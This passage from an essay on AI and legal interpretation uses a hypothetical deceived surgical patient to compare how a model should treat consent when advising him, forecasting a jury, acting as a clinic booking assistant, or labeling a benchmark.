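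Moran's remark supports part of the project Arbel cites it for. Evidence about what many people think could reveal when a judge mistakes her own view for everyone's. But an average can hide a minority's view. Suppose 80 out of 100 people see nothing wrong with a remark at work, and the other 20, who have often been the target of such remarks, find it threatening. A dictionary that reports only the majority view would list the remark as harmless. Reporting the two groups separately would give the judge the information she needs, but she would still have to decide how much weight the minority's experience deserves. Persona prompts don't reliably recover that experience, since some models were less accurate for jurors from disadvantaged groups.

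Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that even if models could closely match ordinary people's answers, this would not make judging objective. In one of their examples, a federal judge in Florida struck down the requirement to wear masks on public transport in 2022. The word "sanitation" in the relevant law could mean either cleaning something or keeping it clean, and a mask mandate fitted only the second meaning. The judge chose the first, which her search of a large collection of texts had found to be more common. The search showed how often people use each meaning, but preferring the more common one was a value choice that the data could not settle.

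Pruss and Allen also argue that crowdsourcing the meaning of law lacks democratic legitimacy. This seems right, at least where the result would override a legislature's decision. Citizens elect the legislators who vote on a statute, but they don't write Reddit comments about consent in order to change the law.

Their objection defeats any claim that a model could discover what consent ought to mean by averaging how people use the word. It is less damaging to Arbel or to Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, who leave the final decision to courts, although a busy judge may treat a precise-looking number as more than evidence. The objection doesn't apply when the question is what other people will think, as when a lawyer prepares for a jury trial.

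### The deceived patient in four tasks

Choosing a standard is easier once we know what someone wants the model to do. Suppose four people bring Marvin's case to the same model.

| Task | Standard it calls for | Answer in Marvin's case |
|---|---|---|
| Advise Marvin on his rights | The law where he lives, as experts apply it | He may have a claim even if he consented |
| Predict a jury | Lay judgment under the judge's instructions | Jurors will probably disagree at first |
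| Decide whether to act on his agreement | A cautious ideal, with the law as a minimum | Stop and tell him the truth |
| Label his case for a benchmark | Whichever concept the benchmark measures | A separate label for each concept |

Marvin himself needs to know the law. One of Sommers's participants had been in almost the same position. His doctor had lied about whether insurance covered a procedure, and he thought he might have grounds to sue, but he felt he had "still consented to the procedure" of his own free will. If a model applied the participant's concept and told Marvin only that he had consented, Marvin might give up a valid claim.

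It would also be a mistake to recite the canonical view and promise Marvin that he will win. In 2003 the Arizona Supreme Court wrote that a battery claim is appropriate if a health care provider obtains consent by fraud, but that case involved a lie about which drug a patient would receive. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a mistake generally defeats consent to being touched only if it concerns the nature of the touching or the harm to expect from it. In Marvin's case the doctor lied about the bill, so a court might well reject a battery claim.

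A fraud claim depends mainly on whether the doctor knowingly lied about something important, and whether Marvin justifiably relied on the lie and lost money as a result. All of that can be true even if Marvin believes he consented to the surgery. The most useful advice is therefore that his claim may not depend on consent, and that he should ask a lawyer in his state.

The doctor's lawyer, preparing for trial, wants to know what jurors will think, even if they are wrong. The model should start from lay judgments, but the 66% who leaned towards consent can't be used alone to forecast the jurors' views reliably, because jurors will also hear a legal definition. In the similar case of Sophia, whose surgeon told the same lie, 60% of participants would have found battery after reading a legal definition.

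The majority's answer is also not a forecast of the verdict. Suppose each of twelve jurors independently has a 60% chance of favouring battery before they deliberate. At least seven would favour it in about 67% of juries, and another 18% of juries would be evenly split. A good model would report this spread and add that discussion could change it. Giving only the majority view would make the doctor's position look much clearer than it is.

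The third person runs the clinic and uses the model as an assistant that can book the operating theatre and charge Marvin's card. The model's input includes a message from the insurer refusing to pay and the fact that Marvin would not have the surgery at his own expense. On the lay concept, his agreement probably counts as consent, and a lawyer might add that the operation would not be battery, but neither point is a good reason for the model to go ahead.

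Under the Hand formula, the assistant should tell Marvin. Telling him takes one message, so the burden is tiny. He would almost certainly refuse if he knew, and the loss is an unwanted, irreversible operation, plus the bill. The assistant can also be stricter than a jury, because it is deciding whether to pause and not whether to make someone pay damages. Sommers's participants may have been reluctant to say that Marvin's surgeon had operated without consent, but nothing in her results suggests that they would have wanted a bystander to keep quiet.

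This strictness needs a limit, because people agree to almost everything on incomplete information, and an assistant that questioned every agreement would be useless. Here the assistant has a strong reason to stop, because it knows that someone has lied about a condition Marvin insisted on. If the assistant had wrongly told Marvin that he was covered, the clinic would have a further reason to stop, since the Canadian airline was held responsible for what its chatbot had told customers.

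The fourth person is writing a benchmark, a set of test questions with answers that researchers use to score models. The obvious question is "Did Marvin consent?", with the majority's "yes" as the correct answer. Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 100% and another gives it 66%, the share of participants who leaned that way. A common scoring method squares the difference between the model's probability and the correct answer, so lower scores are better.

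| Model's answer | Error against the majority label | Average error against individual participants |
|---|---|---|
| 100% yes | 0 | 0.34 |
| 66% yes | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The model that ignores disagreement scores better against the majority label, while the one that reflects it scores better against the participants' own answers. A third model that answered "no" because it applied the canonical view would score badly on both measures, even though nobody had told it which concept to use.

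The author can avoid this by writing separate questions, such as what share of American adults would say that Marvin consented, whether he could sue for battery in Arizona, and whether an assistant should go ahead with the booking. Each question then has its own label, and the label for the last one needs an argument as well as data to support it. Mixing up the questions would matter most if a developer trained a model on the answers. A "yes" that accurately recorded survey answers could teach the clinic's assistant that Marvin had given it permission to book the operation.
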